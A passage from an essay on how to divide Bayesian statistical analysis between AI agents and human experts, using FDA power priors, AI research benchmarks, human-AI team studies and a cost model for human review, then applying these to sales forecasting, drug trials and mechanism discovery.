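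An example shows why these demands matter. A drug lowers blood pressure by an average of 4 points in a trial of 1,000 adults, and by 1 point in a trial of 60 children. The FDA describes a method called a power prior, which raises the adult evidence to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.1, each adult counts as a tenth of a child. If responses vary equally in both groups and the prior contains nothing else, the estimate for children is a weighted average:

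| Power | Adults count as | Estimated effect in children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 patients | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 100 patients | 2.9 |
| 0.02 | 20 patients | 1.8 |

The right power depends on how similar the disease is in adults and children. For two diabetes drugs, FDA reviewers accepted borrowing because they judged the underlying disease similar enough, despite differences in how it progresses. The FDA describes setting such priors as work for several disciplines, in which subject experts judge relevance and statisticians choose the method. It doesn't require any particular software, and a sponsor could meet these requirements while having a language model draft the prior.

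The FDA asks for more than a qualified person's approval, which doesn't always prevent mistakes. A qualified oncologist approved three chatbots' priors for glioblastoma, and the analysis still went wrong. A sponsor who chose 0.1 has to explain to the FDA why it didn't choose 0.02, in enough detail for reviewers to disagree. An agent could write a good explanation, but it can't lose a licence or pay compensation if the explanation is false, so a person or a company has to take responsibility for it. They need not have made the choice themselves, and a company might reasonably accept an agent's prior if its staff can defend it under questioning.

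### What people still do better

Two of the four arguments, those from missing information and accountability, would still hold if the software improved, because somebody must state the aims and bear the consequences. Most other reasons for keeping an expert depend on people currently doing a task better than software, which can change within months.

In the most relevant recent test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. Each model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. A model counted as twice as efficient as the expert if it matched the final score of the best expert attempt in 20 hours.

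Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results was doubling only about every 15 months. At least for this kind of work, experts no longer choose experiments better than models do.

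These problems came with a fast and accurate score, which most Bayesian analyses lack. An analyst estimating a treatment effect, for example, usually has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never tried this version, so it isn't clear whether the model or the experts would have done better.

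The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely took the basic statistical precaution of repeating an experiment with a different random seed, though a line in the instructions might fix this.

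Originality did not clearly distinguish the experts' submissions from the models'. In the models' 540 submissions, Jaffe and Sherburn found many new combinations of known methods and some modified methods, but they found no newly invented components in either group's submissions.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests the choice of which problem to study, which TasteVal does not. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 reached 60% at its highest effort, where guessing would give 50%. This gap does not by itself show that humans judge better, because the labels are themselves human preferences and the benchmark keeps the cases on which people agree. Researchers' initial preferences agreed with one another about as often as expected by chance.

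Completing a long analysis may be harder than any one of its steps. In Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026*, the best agent often completed 60% to 70% of the steps needed to turn a research idea into code and a report, but finished only 3% of the tasks perfectly. If a task had ten independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, all ten would succeed 2.8% of the time. The agents in that test are now several model generations old, but the chances of success still multiply across steps, which is a reason to check after each step rather than once at the end.

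### Whether a reviewer helps

The evidence is mixed on whether adding a person to a good automated system improves results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

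Combining people with AI improved on people alone when the people were more accurate to begin with, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In those cases, people presumably overruled the AI at the wrong times, like an expert who finds too many exceptions to a model's predictions. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

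These experiments predate current models, but a later trial fits the pattern. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) had 92 doctors work through written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

Unlike in most of these tasks, someone reviewing a statistical model may have information the system lacks. Whether the review is worth paying for then depends on how many errors are left to find. For example, if 15% of 10,000 models are wrong (the lowest misspecification rate in the tests described earlier) and automatic checks catch 78% of those, 330 wrong models remain. A reviewer who checks all 10,000 models and catches half of the remaining errors prevents 165, so a review pays for itself if an error costs more than 10,000/165, or about 60,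 times as much as the review.

The half is a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it and to the other assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Net errors prevented per 10,000 reviews | Error must cost this many times the review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 61 |
| Automatic checks catch 62% | 285 | 35 |
| 47% of models are wrong | 517 | 19 |
| Reviewer catches one in ten remaining errors | 33 | 303 |
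| Reviewer also spoils 1% of the sound models | 80 | 125 |

If the reviewer spoiled 2% of the sound models instead of 1%, the review would do more harm than good even if it were free. A reviewer who looks for the same faults as the software may well catch only one in ten of what the software missed. The reviewer is likely to be more useful examining the causal assumptions, which predictive checks can't test, than looking at the residuals again.

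### Two proposals for dividing the work

Thomas Wiecki, a co-creator of PyMC, proposes three layers of verification in *The Agentic Data Science Research Lab*, an article based on a podcast interview. The programmatic layer consists of fixed checks. The agent has to write down its causal assumptions and priors before it builds a model, and the software then runs the sampler and posterior predictive checks. In the agentic layer, a separate agent criticises the first agent's choices. The human layer starts with a person watching every step. Whenever Wiecki can verify a step reliably, he turns it into a skill (a reusable set of instructions) and gradually supervises it less.

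Sampler diagnostics alone caught only 6% of the planted errors described earlier, so Wiecki's expectation that a badly built model will make the sampler "fail and complain loudly" is too optimistic as a general rule. The agentic layer helps, but a critic built on a similar language model may miss the same errors as the agent it criticises. The human layer therefore has to do more than the scheme suggests, at least until somebody has tested the other two layers on known errors.

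Frank Harrell, a biostatistician, describes a different division of work in the abstract of a talk, *Thoughts About the Roles of AI for Statistics* (2026). After two years of using language models, he has had success with statistical programming when he writes the specification and tests the result comprehensively. For statistical theory, he uses the model as a mathematical assistant and critic. He thinks statisticians should embrace AI but also demand better work of themselves because of it.

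Harrell would permanently keep a person at the start and end of the work, while Wiecki would begin with a person involved in every step who later withdraws. Vehtari is closer to Harrell, because he wanted to name some of the components for an agent like AutoStan to test. Wiecki's approach needs tasks that repeat, so that somebody can notice when a skill fails and fix it. Harrell's needs a person who knows in advance what a correct result would look like.

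### A sales forecast, a drug trial and a new mechanism

A chain of shops forecasts next week's sales of 200 products. Wiecki's approach suits this task because the true sales arrive every week. If each forecast has a 95% interval, about 190 of the 200 intervals should contain the true sales, and if only 170 do, software can raise an alarm without an expert. Having an expert review each forecast would rarely be worth the money. Ten minutes of review costs about $20 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn budgeted for experts, so by the calculation above, it pays for itself only if an error would cost more than $1,200.

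A person still has to supply the costs. If a missed sale loses $4 and an unsold item loses $1, the shop should stock enough to meet demand with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Somebody also has to tell the system about relevant events missing from its data, such as a supplier's strike that began this morning. Explaining what caused the sales is a different task from forecasting them. Wiecki gives the example of a new children's toothpaste that raises a company's total sales. The toothpaste may have won customers from competitors or mostly taken them from the company's other products, and a good forecast of total sales doesn't show which happened.

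In a drug trial, errors are expensive and feedback is poor. Even if two statisticians charge $20,000 to review the analysis plan, the review pays for itself if an error would cost at least $1.2 million, which is little for a large trial. Wiecki's gradual withdrawal is a poor fit because a company runs few similar trials and may never learn the true effect. Harrell's division works well because the regulator already requires a protocol, which serves as the specification. An agent can write the code, simulate thousands of trials and rerun the analysis under other priors. It may also find unfavourable studies that the sponsor would prefer to ignore. The sponsor's experts have to choose and defend how much weight the adult evidence should have for children.

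Much of the search for a new scientific mechanism is well suited to automation, although it looks like the task that most needs an expert. Nobody can write Harrell's specification in full, because the aim is to find something nobody has described. But wrong proposals do little harm as long as a new experiment tests the one selected. Agents have already produced psychological models that predicted new participants' answers better than the published theories did. A researcher can let agents propose hundreds of mechanisms and reserve expert time for the few that survive.

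But whether the experiment is a fair test depends on the measurements. Suppose an agent proposes that a protein slows cell growth, and the instrument that measures the protein also responds to temperature. If the incubator runs warmer in the afternoon, the same false pattern could appear in both the original data and the repeat. The technician who runs the instrument may have known about this for years without writing it down.
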